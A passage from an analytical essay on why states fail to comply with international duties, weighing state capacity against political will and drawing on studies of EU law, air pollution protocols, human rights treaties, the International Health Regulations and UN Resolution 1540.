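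Cole's follow-up, *Managing to mitigate abuse* (2016), covered 134 countries from 1984 to 2010. He combined several indicators into one score for bureaucratic capacity and found that people were safer from bodily abuse where state institutions were stronger, whether or not the country was a democracy. To comply with a ban on torture, a government has to train, supervise and sometimes prosecute thousands of police officers and guards.

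Capacity may help only governments that want to use it. Anaya-Muñoz and Murdie (2022), in *The Will and the Way*, tested this by looking for a joint effect of capacity and willingness. They measured willingness by a state's acceptance of procedures that let individuals complain to UN treaty bodies and let those bodies open inquiries. Ratification is a poor measure because it demands little of a state. According to their summary on OpenGlobalRights, also titled *The will and the way*, over 70 percent of countries have ratified six or more of the core human rights treaties, but only about 20 percent have accepted a similar number of these procedures.

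Using data from 1985 to 2013, one study found that human rights practices improved when a state had a capable bureaucracy and was also willing, by the study's measure, and that neither was enough alone. It describes the United States as capable but with an abysmal record, and Myanmar early in Aung San Suu Kyi's government as willing but incapable.

The main results disappear when the model includes fixed effects for both country and year. This model compares each country with itself over time, after removing changes common to all countries. Anaya-Muñoz and Murdie argue that fixed effects are unsuitable here. They want to explain average differences across countries, and fixed effects can bias a model that also includes the previous year's level of abuse. Those are fair reasons, but the main results are still better evidence that capable and willing countries treat people well than that a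 country will treat people better once it becomes more capable.

*Building capacity, building rights?*, a study of labour rights in 85 developing countries, comes closer to testing change. It finds that changes in state capacity go with changes in labour rights only where workers have more political representation, for example through unions, left-wing parties or democracy. The study measures willingness to comply by who holds power in the country, so it also doesn't depend on what a government signs.

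Even reporting seems to require both capacity and will. Creamer and Simmons found that whether a government submits the reports it owes under the Convention against Torture depends on its commitment to human rights, its institutional capacity, and whether its neighbours submit theirs. Incapacity alone may therefore not explain the missing reports under the Montreal Protocol.

### Tests in Europe and at the WTO

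European governments have fewer problems with basic capacity, so their breaches are a useful comparison. *Obstinate and Inefficient* (Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) used more than 6,300 violations of European Union law to test why some members break it more often than others. Members with more effective bureaucracies complied better. Compliance did not vary with national income per head or with a government's freedom from domestic groups that could block its decisions, although both are sometimes used as measures of capacity.

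In *Why noncompliance* (2021), Börzel attributes breaches of EU law to a combination of administrative capacity, voting power and political controversy. Her results don't fit the simple view that poorer states comply less. Breaches have declined since the single market was completed, and she finds that the newer members in central and eastern Europe are not to blame for those that remain. The remaining breaches are concentrated in laws that protect citizens' rights.

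That book mainly covers rules for the internal market. In the review *Why Noncompliance?*, Finke points to more serious failures elsewhere. Most EU members did not comply with a scheme to resettle migrants, and states that use the euro broke the pact that limits their deficits and debts. It is hard to blame either failure mainly on a shortage of officials.

Air pollution allows a more precise test because a treaty can set each country a numerical target. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol gave European states targets for four pollutants, to be met by 2010. In 2018, Kokkvoll Tveit tested Chayes and Chayes's three explanations for noncompliance against the protocol. The text was clear, and nobody disputed its meaning. The parties had enough time, and unexpected events explained only a small part of the shortfalls. States with more capacity did not comply more.

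Norway is rich and well governed, yet it fell far short of its target for nitrogen oxides, which cause acid rain and smog. Experts had warned the government early on, and a 1999 study estimated that compliance would cost 200 to 300 million kroner a year, which Norway could easily afford. Officials repeatedly proposed a tax on the emissions, but ministers did not introduce one until 2007. Meanwhile, other ministries were helping companies find and extract more oil and gas, which increased the emissions.

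Kokkvoll Tveit argues in *Norms, Incentives, or Deadlines?* (2018) that neither approach explains this well. Norway had the capacity to comply, and it eventually imposed the tax, so it didn't simply ignore the treaty. It seems to have wanted to comply, but less than it wanted oil revenue.

A larger study, *Does capacity increase compliance?* (2020), covers 31 states and 176 national targets under five European air pollution protocols, and found that capacity had a negative effect. A one-point rise on the World Bank's Government Effectiveness scale, which runs from about −2.5 to 2.5, was associated with emissions about 11 percent worse relative to the target. One point is roughly the difference between Finland and Portugal. The proposed explanation is that a capable state with little desire to comply is also better at pursuing the things it wants more, such as oil in Norway's case.

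The estimated effect of capacity on compliance stays negative when the analysis allows for the size of each required cut and, in some versions, for economic growth, though it is less certain in a few versions. Shrinking industries, as in the Soviet successor states, therefore seem unlikely to be the only reason the weaker states did better. The explanation for their better compliance is less secure, since the statistics include no measure of how much each state wanted to comply. Almost all the countries are also in the middle or upper part of the world range for capacity.

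*To Enforce or Manage* (Krishnamurthy 2018), a statistical study of compliance with WTO rulings, also found that domestic political and economic interests predicted breaches better than capacity did. But this may not hold where states have less capacity or obligations demand more of it. The United States and the European Union are the most frequent defendants at the WTO, and both have plenty of trade lawyers. Complying with a ruling may also only require a government to drop a tariff, which is politically painful but takes few officials.

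These results can be reconciled if capacity matters mostly up to a point. Once a state has enough capacity to carry out a duty, having more makes little difference, and whether it complies depends on what it wants. Most European states probably have enough to meet their air pollution obligations, but many of the 134 countries in Cole's data probably don't have enough to control their police. If so, the management approach would be more useful for fragile states and for duties that involve supervising many people, and the enforcement approach for rich states that could gain from cheating. No study here estimates what share of all breaches comes from incapacity.

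### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Governments partly choose their own capacity. Suppose the ministry with 20 officials needs ten more to carry out its third treaty, and the government buys a presidential aircraft instead. A researcher who counts officials will conclude that the state can't comply. But B, as used above, was large enough, and the government chose not to spend it on officials. Studies that treat capacity as given will count some unwillingness as inability. Obligation overload leads to the opposite mistake, because an overloaded state looks unwilling when it is unable.

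The usual measures of state capacity don't show whether a state cannot comply or will not. *Beyond State Capacity* (Williams 2020) points out that outsiders mostly see what a bureaucracy does, which usually differs from what it could do. If ministers tell competent inspectors to leave a friend's factory alone, for example, the inspectorate may look weak to those who rate it.

Measures of will have a similar problem. Accepting a UN complaints procedure is a sign of commitment, but answering complaints takes lawyers, so a government with few of them might sensibly decline. Short-sightedness is also hard to distinguish from incapacity, because governments that expect to fall soon often run weak states. A study may attribute their breaches to weak bureaucracies when their leaders didn't care about the future.

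Governments also have reasons to misstate why they fail to comply. A government may plead inability because doing so could bring money and sympathy, whereas admitting it never meant to comply could bring sanctions. Some leaders may instead claim to have rejected a rule they could not meet, because they would rather look defiant than helpless.

A state's performance on similar tasks can sometimes help show whether it cannot comply or will not. Norway had developed its oil industry so skilfully that it was implausible that it could not tax emissions. Likewise, if a government says it has no one to inspect factories for pollution but inspects the same factories every month for unpaid tax, its excuse is weak. The comparison is imperfect, since a tax inspector may not know how to test a river for solvent. Often a regime will have to act without knowing why a state has failed to comply, which is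 one reason to combine assistance with the threat of sanctions, as Tallberg recommends in *Paths to Compliance* (2002).

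## How can a duty beyond a state's means do harm?

A state that fails to meet a duty has usually done something in response to it. It may have moved staff, passed a law, set up an agency or filed a misleading report, and any of these can harm the country or weaken the treaty. Critics of demanding obligations describe several ways this could happen, each of which depends on conditions that don't always hold.

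### Officials taken from other work

A duty can do harm by taking scarce officials away from work that is worth more than the work on the treaty. This happens only if the officials could do that other work and nobody else is available to replace them. If a donor pays a foreign lawyer to draft a law on fish stocks, for example, the ministry of health loses little, although some official still has to brief the lawyer.

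Timor-Leste seems to be a case where an international duty competed with more basic legal work. The UN Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee reviews each country's laws against terrorism and makes detailed recommendations, which its experts expect governments to treat as supremely important. Davis and Kingsbury report that Timor-Leste came under pressure to adopt detailed counter-terrorism laws before it had its own criminal code or a fully working system for making laws. A terrorism law normally relies on a criminal code for general rules, such as when helping someone commit a crime is itself a crime. A country with few legal drafters would do better to write the code first, since it also covers theft, assault and murder.

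The committee could fairly reply that other states have an interest in what Timor-Leste does first, because money raised in one country can pay for an attack in another. But the committee doesn't suffer the consequences if ordinary criminal law has to wait. Davis and Kingsbury give the example in one sentence, without a source, and don't say what the drafters would otherwise have done. The example is therefore better evidence of a misplaced priority than of harm.

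Governments with very little money probably face such trade-offs often. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2017), in *Building State Capability*, cite an estimate that Afghanistan's government had about $10 a year to spend per citizen from its own revenue, or $105 including aid, compared with $17,554 in the United States. Davis and Kingsbury add that fragile states move officials abruptly from one sector to another, depending on who is complaining loudest or which donor is paying. Much of the work produces nothing lasting because the officials leave before finishing it.

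### Copying the form

Under the Universal Postal Union's convention, a country that receives an undeliverable foreign letter must send it back within 30 days. Researchers tested compliance by posting ten wrongly addressed letters to each of 159 countries. According to Andrews and colleagues, Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned all ten within 90 days. Twenty-five countries, including Liberia, returned none in that time. In the poorest quarter of countries, fewer than one letter in ten came back. All these governments had accepted the same rule, so differences in policy can't explain the results.

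Isomorphic mimicry means adopting the outward form of a working institution without its function. Andrews and colleagues take the idea from sociologists who noticed that organisations gain legitimacy by resembling successful ones, and from biology, where the harmless scarlet kingsnake has the colours of the deadly coral snake. An agency needs others to keep funding it and accepting its authority. It can persuade them by getting results or, more quickly, by looking like an agency that gets results. Looking like one works well when those judging it check its laws, organisation chart and training sessions. Treaty bodies often have to judge states this way, because they can read a customs law from abroad much more easily than they can watch a customs post.

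Andrews and colleagues report that in 2012 Uganda's anti-corruption laws scored 99 out of 100 in a rating by the watchdog Global Integrity, while large corruption scandals continued. They also report that Mozambique's system for managing public money averaged a B for its written rules and a C for what officials did. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews 2012) describes a modern courthouse and jail that a foreign assistance mission built in Solomon Islands for millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases grew.

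These cases clearly show waste. A copied institution does further harm only if it gets in the way of something better. It could do so by satisfying donors who would otherwise have pressed for results, or by taking the place of an agency that might have worked. Davis and Kingsbury describe how this might happen when donors insist on an anti-corruption commission modelled on Hong Kong's. A fragile state that sets one up in a hurry may have to staff it with unsuitable people, who then keep the jobs for decades and may even create new channels for corruption.

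Mozambique comes closest to a documented case. Officials there told researchers that the new budget system required management skills they didn't have, and that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed. A simpler system might have served them better. Similarly, a treaty that prescribes a particular kind of agency can rule out local arrangements that would have worked. Rich countries use different arrangements. The Dutch state, for example, pays for pupils to attend schools of their choice instead of running a large centralised school service, and Dutch pupils do at least as well as the average for rich countries.

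But a copied rule can be harmless. There is no reason to think Liberia's post office became worse at delivering mail because its government had promised to return misaddressed letters.

### Too much weight too soon

Premature load-bearing means giving a weak institution tasks so far beyond its strength that it becomes weaker. Andrews and colleagues illustrate it with the building of a bridge across a chasm. The builders shoot a thread across, use it to pull a string, then a rope, and finally a steel cable. If they send a heavy load across on the string, the string breaks and they have to start again.

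In an office that collects taxes or duties, the load is the temptation to break the rules. If a government raises a tariff, importers gain more by avoiding it and can offer customs officers larger bribes. An office with good supervision and a strong sense of purpose may withstand this. In a weaker office, enough officers may give in that honest work becomes the exception, and those officers are then likely to take bribes over other rules too. For the theory to hold, the damage must spread beyond the original duty, and the office must have been able to grow stronger under a lighter load. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews make both claims in *Capability Traps?* (2010). They argue that institutions which fail like this also lose some of their ability to improve later, and they call such demands "counterproductive and unethical at worst".

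Tariff records from Kenya and Pakistan provide some evidence. The share of a product's value that customs collected rose with the official rate until that rate reached about 60 percent. Beyond that, higher official rates brought in no more.

Construction permits follow a similar pattern. Firms reported waiting 47 days on average in countries where following the law to the letter would take more than 300 days, and 58 days in countries where it would take fewer than 200. Andrews and colleagues conclude that once rules become too strict for a state to enforce, firms and officials make private deals instead of following them.

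Both results show that strict rules lost their effect, but not that institutions broke down. Kenya's customs officers collected about as much at very high official rates as at 60 percent. If the high rates had overwhelmed the customs office, collections should have fallen, including on goods with low tariffs. Neither case involves an international obligation, but tariffs resemble many treaty obligations in giving private firms a reason to bribe officials to ignore violations.

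The theory matters more if capacity grows slowly, because a weak state then can't build enough of it in a few years to meet a duty. Andrews and colleagues combined three indices to score the capability of 102 developing countries from 0 to 10. They rated 49 of the countries weak or very weak in 2012, and 36 of those had been losing capability since 1996.

They also project how long a country would need to reach a score of 6.5, slightly above Uruguay's. The calculation is

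years needed = (6.5 − C)/g

where C is the country's score and g is how much the score rises each year. Guatemala scored 3.43 in 2012. It had been independent since 1839, and Andrews and colleagues assume that it began at 2.5, roughly the least a functioning state can have. Its score would then have risen by 0.93 in 173 years, or about 0.0054 a year. At that rate it needs another 570 years or so. At 0.032 a year, a pace that only a tenth of countries exceeded, it would get there in 2108. Its score actually fell between 1996 and 2012, and if that continued it would never get there.

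Pritchett and colleagues did a similar calculation in 2012 with different indices and a harder target, Singapore. Myanmar would need 300 years to reach that target, and the 15 weakest countries would need 672 on average.

Andrews and colleagues say that these figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and they are sensitive to the starting point. If Guatemala's score in 1839 had been 1 instead of 2.5, the same formula would give about 220 years. The recent declines may also be partly an artefact, because one of the indices is rescaled every year to keep the world average constant, so a country can lose points just because others improve. Another index, which isn't rescaled, shows a larger average decline, but it also relies on expert ratings, and the experts may have become stricter.

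Even if capability grows this slowly, the projections don't show that heavy duties are the reason. War, oil money or bad government could produce the same numbers. Testing the theory would require comparing similar states with heavier and lighter duties, which Andrews and colleagues don't do.

### Tolerated and hidden breaches

Other mechanisms mainly damage the treaty. Fuller's worry that overlooked breaches weaken respect for law applies to treaties too. States that could comply may see weak states' breaches go unpunished and expect the same treatment.

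The earlier condition for compliance assumed that a state which breaks the treaty is certain to be punished. If the state thinks punishment has only a probability p, the condition becomes

G ≤ p × L × d/(1 − d)

In the earlier example, punishment that was certain to follow deterred violations worth up to 20 to the state. If p falls to one half, the same punishment deters only violations worth up to 10, so a capable state that stands to gain 15 would no longer comply.

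But p falls for capable states only if they expect the regime to treat them like weak ones. A government like Norway's would have trouble persuading anyone that it deserved the same leniency as Somalia. The danger is greater when outsiders can't easily tell inability from unwillingness, or when a regime ignores breaches without saying why. If a regime openly excuses a particular state for a stated reason, other states have much less basis for expecting the same treatment.

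A state may also hide its failure, which keeps other members from learning which states need help. Suppose a government would lose 10 in aid and reputation if it admitted a breach, and 15 if it concealed the breach and was found out. If the chance of discovery is 40 percent, it would lose only 6 on average by concealing the breach, so it has a reason to lie. It would not have this reason if it could meet the duty. The reason also exists only if the regime relies on states' own reports and treats honest failures harshly.

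A state may hide a breach for reasons other than incapacity, as the Soviet Union did when it falsified its whaling data despite having plenty of officials. A government may also fail to report its chemical imports because it has no records of them.

A government that can neither comply with a treaty nor hide its breach may prefer to leave. It will do so if the expected penalties outweigh the benefits of membership and withdrawal is possible. It can't withdraw from a Security Council resolution or, in practice, escape the standards whose breach leads to financial blacklisting.

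### Treaties followed by worse practice

The strongest statistical case that treaties can do harm comes from research on human rights. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) compared 166 countries over nearly 40 years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Hathaway found that ratification was not reliably associated with better practice for any treaty, and that for several it seemed to be associated with worse practice. She suggested that ratifying a treaty is an easy way for a government to show good intentions, which can relieve the pressure on it to change its practices.

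In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each state's use of murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment on a five-level scale, based mostly on the US State Department's annual reports. They also counted how many of six core human rights treaties each state had ratified. States that had ratified more treaties were more repressive, even after allowing for income, trade, population, democracy and past repression.

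An otherwise average democracy had a 30 percent chance of widespread repression, the middle level of the scale, if it had ratified all six treaties, compared with 18 percent if it had ratified none. For an autocracy, the chances were 42 and 28 percent. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that some governments use ratification to deflect pressure from others. Ratifying makes them look respectable, and the treaty bodies can't punish them if they become more violent.

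The same study found that states respected human rights more when their citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui think these organisations use the treaties to shame governments, including some that never ratified. If so, comparing states that ratified with states that did not misses some of the good that treaties do, because both groups benefit.

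One objection is that governments choose whether and when to join, so a government that expects unrest might ratify a treaty to improve its image and then repress the unrest as it had already planned. The treaty would come before the repression without causing it. This selection can also have the opposite effect, since governments that already behave well may find it easier to join. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui reran their analysis with the treaty count and other explanatory factors taken from a year earlier, and got much the same results. This helps establish the order of events, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that governments joined because they were already planning repression.

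Another objection is that the measure of repression changed. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, argued that monitors such as Amnesty International and the State Department have become stricter. They look harder for abuse and in more places, and they count more acts as abuse. A country that behaved the same way in 1980 and 2000 could therefore get a worse score in 2000. Because states also join more treaties over time, stricter scoring could make treaties look harmful.

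Fariss built a statistical model that allows the standard behind the annual ratings to change over time. It anchors the ratings to records of particular events, such as mass killings, which researchers can revise when new evidence appears. On the corrected measure, respect for human rights improved over time, and states that had ratified the Convention against Torture had better human rights records than states that had not. The correction assumes that the standard for recording these events stayed constant. It could also mislead if governments replaced massacres with torture that was easier to hide.

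Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's own results partly support Fariss. When they controlled for yearly changes common to all countries, which should remove much of the effect of stricter scoring, the estimated harm shrank and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

They had also considered whether ratification attracted closer attention. For 14 countries, they compared the State Department's section on torture three years before the country ratified the torture convention with the section three years after. They saw no systematic change due to ratification. But by their own word counts, the section grew longer in 11 of the 14 countries, and its average length rose from about 260 words to about 550. That doesn't prove ratification caused the extra scrutiny, but we would expect such growth if monitors everywhere were reporting more.

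None of this research separates inability from insincerity. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui write that many governments ratify "without the will or capability" to carry out the treaties. Their analysis includes income per person but no measure of the bureaucracy's capacity. It also scores torture by police the same whether the government ordered it or couldn't control the police. Their explanation, that governments use treaties as a shield, is mostly about insincerity.

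If duties beyond a state's means caused practices to worsen after ratification, the decline should be greatest in states with weak bureaucracies, even among governments that wanted to comply. Anaya-Muñoz and Murdie's study, described earlier, measures both capacity and will, but it examines which states have better practices, not whether joining a treaty made practices worse.

### Worse than what?

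Of these mechanisms, copying the form has the best evidence. The postal experiment and the Mozambican grades provide measurements of it, though there is much less evidence that it does more than waste money. The diversion of officials comes second. It follows almost automatically when a state has more obligations than it can handle, but the Timor-Leste example doesn't measure what the country lost. Premature load-bearing is third, because the data on tariffs and permits show that rules stopped working, not that institutions collapsed. Tolerated and hidden breaches can't be ranked yet, because none of these works was designed to test them. Research on human rights treaties doesn't change the ranking, because its results depend on how abuse is measured and may reflect bad faith.

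How strong the evidence looks also depends on what "counterproductive" means. Suppose a treaty is meant to stop leaks at 100 factories, and a government has only a few inspectors. Without the treaty, they would stop 20 leaks. If it required them to inspect the 50 most dangerous factories, they would do it properly and stop 50. If it required them to visit all 100, they would rush, miss most of the problems and stop 30. The duty to visit all 100 is therefore counterproductive compared with the lighter duty, but not compared with having no treaty.

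A duty beyond a state's means would be counterproductive in the strong sense only if it led to worse results than no duty at all. Those results should include effects outside the treaty. For example, if inspectors who used to check the water supply were moved to treaty work, the duty could reduce the leaks it targets and still make people sicker.

A duty can be worse than no duty, which is a reason to drop it or keep the state out of the treaty, or worse than a lighter duty, which is a reason to rewrite it. Hathaway, like Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, addresses the first possibility by comparing states that ratified with states that did not. Andrews and colleagues mostly have the second in mind, which is more plausible because a duty can be worse than a lighter one without doing any damage. But showing this would take evidence on similar states under heavier and lighter versions of the same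 duty, which none of these studies provides.

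## Can a demanding duty build the capacity it needs?

A state that can already meet a duty doesn't need to hire or train anyone when it signs. Treaty-makers therefore sometimes ask for more than many states can do, hoping that governments will build the missing capacity to keep their promise.

A demanding duty could help build capacity in several ways. A health minister who wants a national laboratory can tell the finance minister that the country is bound to have one. Donors can treat the duty's requirements as a list of things to pay for. If the government sets up an agency to carry out the duty, the agency's staff will argue for keeping it. Citizens can cite the duty when they complain or go to court. Officials who have to write a report may find problems they didn't know about.

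The state in the earlier example needed capacity costing 12 and could spend only 8. If the duty helps the health minister win 2 more from the budget and leads a donor to give another 2, the state can meet a duty that was beyond its means when it signed. But if the 2 from the budget is taken from malaria clinics, the state has partly moved capacity from one task to another.

### The International Health Regulations

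The International Health Regulations are probably the largest attempt to build capacity in this way. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the current version in 2005, after the SARS outbreak, and it took effect in June 2007. *A closer look at the international health regulations capacities in Lebanon* lists eight core capacities that every party must develop, including surveillance, laboratories, trained staff, suitable laws and an office through which WHO can reach the government. Parties must also be ready to act at airports, ports and border crossings, and to deal with animal diseases, contaminated food, chemical accidents and radiation.

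The regulations gave states five years, until June 2012. A state that could justify the delay and had a plan could take two more years, and in exceptional cases another two. By late 2014 only about a third of the parties had told WHO that they had the capacities.

Ebola was then spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, where it eventually killed more than 11,000 people. The outbreak in Guinea had gone on for about three months before a laboratory identified the virus. The regulations had bound all three countries since 2007. The duty had clearly not given them surveillance that worked when they needed it, though they might have been even less prepared without the regulations.

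### From self-scoring to outside evaluation

States must report to WHO every year on how far they have developed the capacities. According to WHO's *The Global Health Observatory*, states have assessed themselves by questionnaire since 2010, and the current questionnaire covers 15 capacities with 35 indicators. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* reports that states' participation was unsatisfactory at first. In 2016 WHO added the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review in which foreign experts and a country's own officials score the country together.

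*An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations (IHR) core capacity scores and health coverage* compared countries' self-ratings with ratings by outside experts. Countries that rated themselves highly also tended to get high ratings from the experts, with correlations between about 0.5 and 0.8 on matching items. But the experts were generally stricter. On coordination between ministries, for example, countries gave themselves an average of 64.7 out of 100, while the experts gave them 2.73 out of 5, or about 55 out of 100. Self-ratings therefore seem to be informative but somewhat inflated.

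In states' self-assessments to WHO for 2024, the global score was 64 out of 100. WHO's *SPAR* database gives China 94. Romania scored 62, well below the European region's 74. Timor-Leste scored 51, rating itself 73 for communicating risks to the public but only 20 each for chemical events and radiation.

Scores don't always rise. In the Western Pacific, the average score rose from 68 percent in 2021 to 72 percent in 2022, then fell to 66 percent in 2023 (*Progress on International Health Regulations core capacities in the Western Pacific Region*). Capacity may have shrunk when pandemic spending ended, or officials may have begun scoring themselves more strictly.

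Almost every state now files its self-assessment. In 2025, 191 of the 197 parties did so, according to figures from WHO's latest report on the regulations cited in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an article for the campaign group Third World Network.

The same report contains a figure closer to actual performance. When WHO hears of a possible outbreak, it asks the government concerned to verify it, and a first reply is due within 24 hours. WHO sent 255 such requests in 2025, and governments answered 61 percent of them in time. Some of the governments that missed the deadline may have been short of staff, and others may have been reluctant to admit to an outbreak. Either way, filling in a questionnaire is much easier than answering WHO's questions about a suspected epidemic, so the high rate of filing could partly be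 isomorphic mimicry.

Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, complained that WHO did not state in its report which capacities had improved during the year or where international money had gone. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether assistance raised capacity where donors spent the money.

### The pandemic as a test

COVID-19 tested these capacities in every country at about the same time. *Learning from COVID-19*, a systematic review, found nine studies that compared self-assessment scores with pandemic outcomes. Countries with higher scores generally had fewer cases and deaths, but some high scorers had severe outbreaks. The review recommends adding indicators of how systems operate in a crisis. Satria and Tsai (2025) are more negative. They set out to explain why the scores had failed to predict how well countries controlled the disease, and compared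 the scores with ratings of countries' resilience to COVID-19 in 2021.

Cases and deaths measure these capacities imperfectly. A country with good laboratories finds more of its infections, which makes its record look worse. Rich countries also have older populations, who were more likely to die of the disease. And a government with excellent surveillance can still ignore what it learns, since the regulations require states to be able to respond but can't ensure that a president listens to the health ministry.

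Ordinary outbreaks may be a fairer test. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores* cites a study of infectious disease threats between 2010 and 2016, in which a 10 percent rise in capacity scores was associated with 14 to 20 percent fewer incidents that crossed borders. That suggests the capacities are worth having, but it doesn't show that the regulations produced them, since richer and better-run states would probably have had better laboratories anyway.

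### New rules and less money

The original regulations set a deadline but provided no reliable funding for meeting it. In May 2024, the World Health Assembly adopted amendments meant to correct this. They took effect on 19 September 2025, although Ramakrishnan counts 11 states that rejected them and two that entered reservations. The amendments create a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to work out what states need and help them find the money. It isn't a new fund, and no state owes it a fixed contribution.

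The amendments also add a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, and require each state to have a national authority that coordinates its work under the regulations. A new committee of member states can advise on implementation but can't impose penalties. During an outbreak, WHO must now assess whether countries can get the vaccines, tests and treatments they need.

Funding has so far fallen. Ramakrishnan reports that donors met only 58 percent of WHO's emergency appeal in 2025 and that WHO's emergency programme lost 23 percent of its staff. The appeal mostly funds WHO's own emergency work, but a smaller WHO also has fewer people to train and advise governments.

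At the World Health Assembly in May 2026, India said there were still gaps in financing and in countries' ability to meet the requirements, according to notes by the People's Health Movement, a network of health campaigners (PHM, 2026). Togo reported that it had launched a plan to meet the minimum requirements. Uganda's delegate said that the country's current Ebola outbreak was under control, took this as a sign of the importance of preparedness, and asked for predictable financing.

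Donors' priorities can also affect which capacities a country builds. Ramakrishnan writes that one of the main disputes over the amendments was that international assistance goes mostly into surveillance, which donors prefer, rather than response. Surveillance in a poor country gives other countries warning of an outbreak, while response capacity mainly helps the people who live there. A duty that attracts donors may therefore leave a country able to detect an epidemic but not to treat patients.

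### Resolution 1540

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is a harder case, because many of the states it binds had little interest in the problem. The Council adopted it in April 2004, soon after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted to running a black market in nuclear technology. The resolution requires every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state groups, account for and guard the materials used to make them, police its borders and control its exports.

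The duty binds every state, whether or not it agreed, and takes no direct account of capacity. But the resolution requires "appropriate effective" measures, which leaves some room for a country with no nuclear materials to do less than one with reactors. It recognises that some states will need help, but only invites others to provide it. A committee of the Council passes requests on to possible donors but has no assistance fund. A request can therefore go unanswered without anyone violating the resolution.

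The Council asked for first reports within six months. By the committee's 2016 review, more than 170 of the UN's 193 members had sent at least one, and most of the rest were in Africa. The committee keeps a table of recorded measures for each state, and the total number of measures grew between its 2011 and 2016 reviews. The tables listed more measures on nuclear and chemical weapons than on biological ones.

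One plausible reason is that nuclear and chemical weapons each have an international agency that sends inspectors, provides model laws and trains officials, while the treaty on biological weapons has no comparable agency. This would suggest that assistance and feedback matter more than the resolution itself. But states may also find biological materials harder to control because hospitals and farms use so many of them.

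The committee's tables mostly show whether a law or procedure exists. An export control law, like Somalia's licences for ozone-depleting chemicals, can count as progress even if no customs officer could recognise a controlled item. The growth in recorded measures is therefore good evidence that the resolution led states to pass laws, but much weaker evidence that it made those states better at stopping smugglers.

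### Reporting on human rights

Reporting can also build capacity. Governments that join the main UN human rights treaties must regularly report to committees of independent experts, who question their officials and publish recommendations. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons 2019) examines how this affects torture. This and other studies have found that the more often states take part in these reviews, the better they later treat people, at least under the conventions on torture and on discrimination against women.

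Creamer and Simmons (2020), in *The Proof is in the Process*, propose four mechanisms that could explain this. They examined four treaties, covering civil and political rights, torture, women's rights and children's rights. They and their assistants read and scored every report that states had submitted, up to 2011 for the torture treaty and 2014 for the others.

The first mechanism is elite socialisation. Officials who repeatedly prepare reports and meet the committee's experts may come to accept its standards. If so, their reports should become more candid and more responsive to earlier criticism. This mostly happened, though candour did not keep rising in recent reports on children's rights and on civil and political rights.

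A second mechanism is learning and capacity building. To answer a committee's questions, a government may have to start collecting data. In 1990, fewer than 10 percent of reports on civil and political rights contained relevant statistics. The share rose steadily from about 1995 to 2005 and has varied since. The committee's experts also tell governments what other countries have tried. One suggested that Chile prosecute human traffickers under its money-laundering laws, as Argentina had begun to do.

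Reporting can also mobilise people at home. After Ecuador reported to the UN Committee against Torture in 2009, a local foundation for victims of violence sent the committee an account of ill-treatment in detention that contradicted the government's. The committee noted these contradictions in its conclusions. In Latin America, newspapers wrote more about the torture and women's rights treaties in the year their country was reviewed.

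The fourth mechanism is the development of law. Regional courts increasingly cite the committees. For example, after 107 suspected gang members died in a Honduran prison, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights drew on recommendations from three of the committees when it ordered Honduras to change its law on unlawful association.

Only learning directly adds to a state's capacity. The other three mechanisms mostly make a government more willing to act or put more pressure on it to act. Creamer and Simmons show that all four mechanisms operate, but they don't test whether any of them causes better treatment. They also can't tell whether the statistics in the reports are accurate, so they would have trouble distinguishing a ministry that has learned to count prisoners from one that has only learned to fill in tables.

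### Who manages to report

States need some capacity before they can benefit from reporting. *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights* (Creamer and Simmons 2015) found that the UN Committee against Torture had received 313 of the 506 reports due by January 2012. Only 19 had arrived on time, and 65 were more than five years late. Somalia's first report was 20 years overdue in 2011.

The coefficients imply that, other things being equal, states with a national human rights institution (an independent public body that monitors and promotes rights) had roughly three times the odds of submitting a report. Such a body provides staff who know the treaty, but a government that creates one may also care more about human rights. A country's record on torture made no clear difference to whether it reported.

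National income did not predict reporting on torture either. The 2020 article, however, drawing on several studies, says that richer states are considerably more likely to report. Income may matter more for some treaties than others, or mostly because richer states can afford the institutions that write reports.

New democracies were less likely to report on torture, but those that did wrote unusually good reports. This may be because a new government is eager to break with the past but has few people available to write about it. This is a problem for the idea that duties build capacity, because the states that would learn most from a review may be the least able to take part.

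Creamer and Simmons find that states that have joined more treaties are more likely to submit a report, and that submitting one does not make a state less likely to submit another. They conclude that states fail to report because their capacity is low, and reject the common complaint that states have too many reports to write.

That evidence counts against fatigue as a general explanation, but it doesn't rule out obligation overload in the weakest states, because states that join many treaties may already have more officials. Five reports may be easy for Sweden but too many for Somalia, so the weight of the obligations and the state's capacity aren't really separate explanations.

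### What helps a stretching duty work

Neither the health regulations nor Resolution 1540 can clearly show that duties cause capacity to grow, because both bind almost every state and leave hardly any others for comparison. WHO's questionnaires also began three years after the regulations took effect, so they don't record states' initial capacity, and WHO has since changed the questions.

Human rights reporting provides better evidence because some states report far more often than others. According to Creamer and Simmons, states that report don't start with better rights records than those that don't. This makes it less likely that governments that already respect rights are just more willing to report. But a government might start reporting because it has already decided to reform, in which case the changes might have happened without the reports. The estimated effects are also modest.

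The evidence is limited, so the conditions under which a demanding duty builds capacity are partly guesswork. The most obvious condition is money. If the duty doesn't increase what the government can spend, whether from its own budget or from donors, a state that couldn't afford to comply when it signed still won't be able to.

Feedback also matters if it concerns results. A government that learns it took four days to answer WHO about an outbreak knows what to fix. If it learns only that its laws are incomplete, it may pass another law and stop there.

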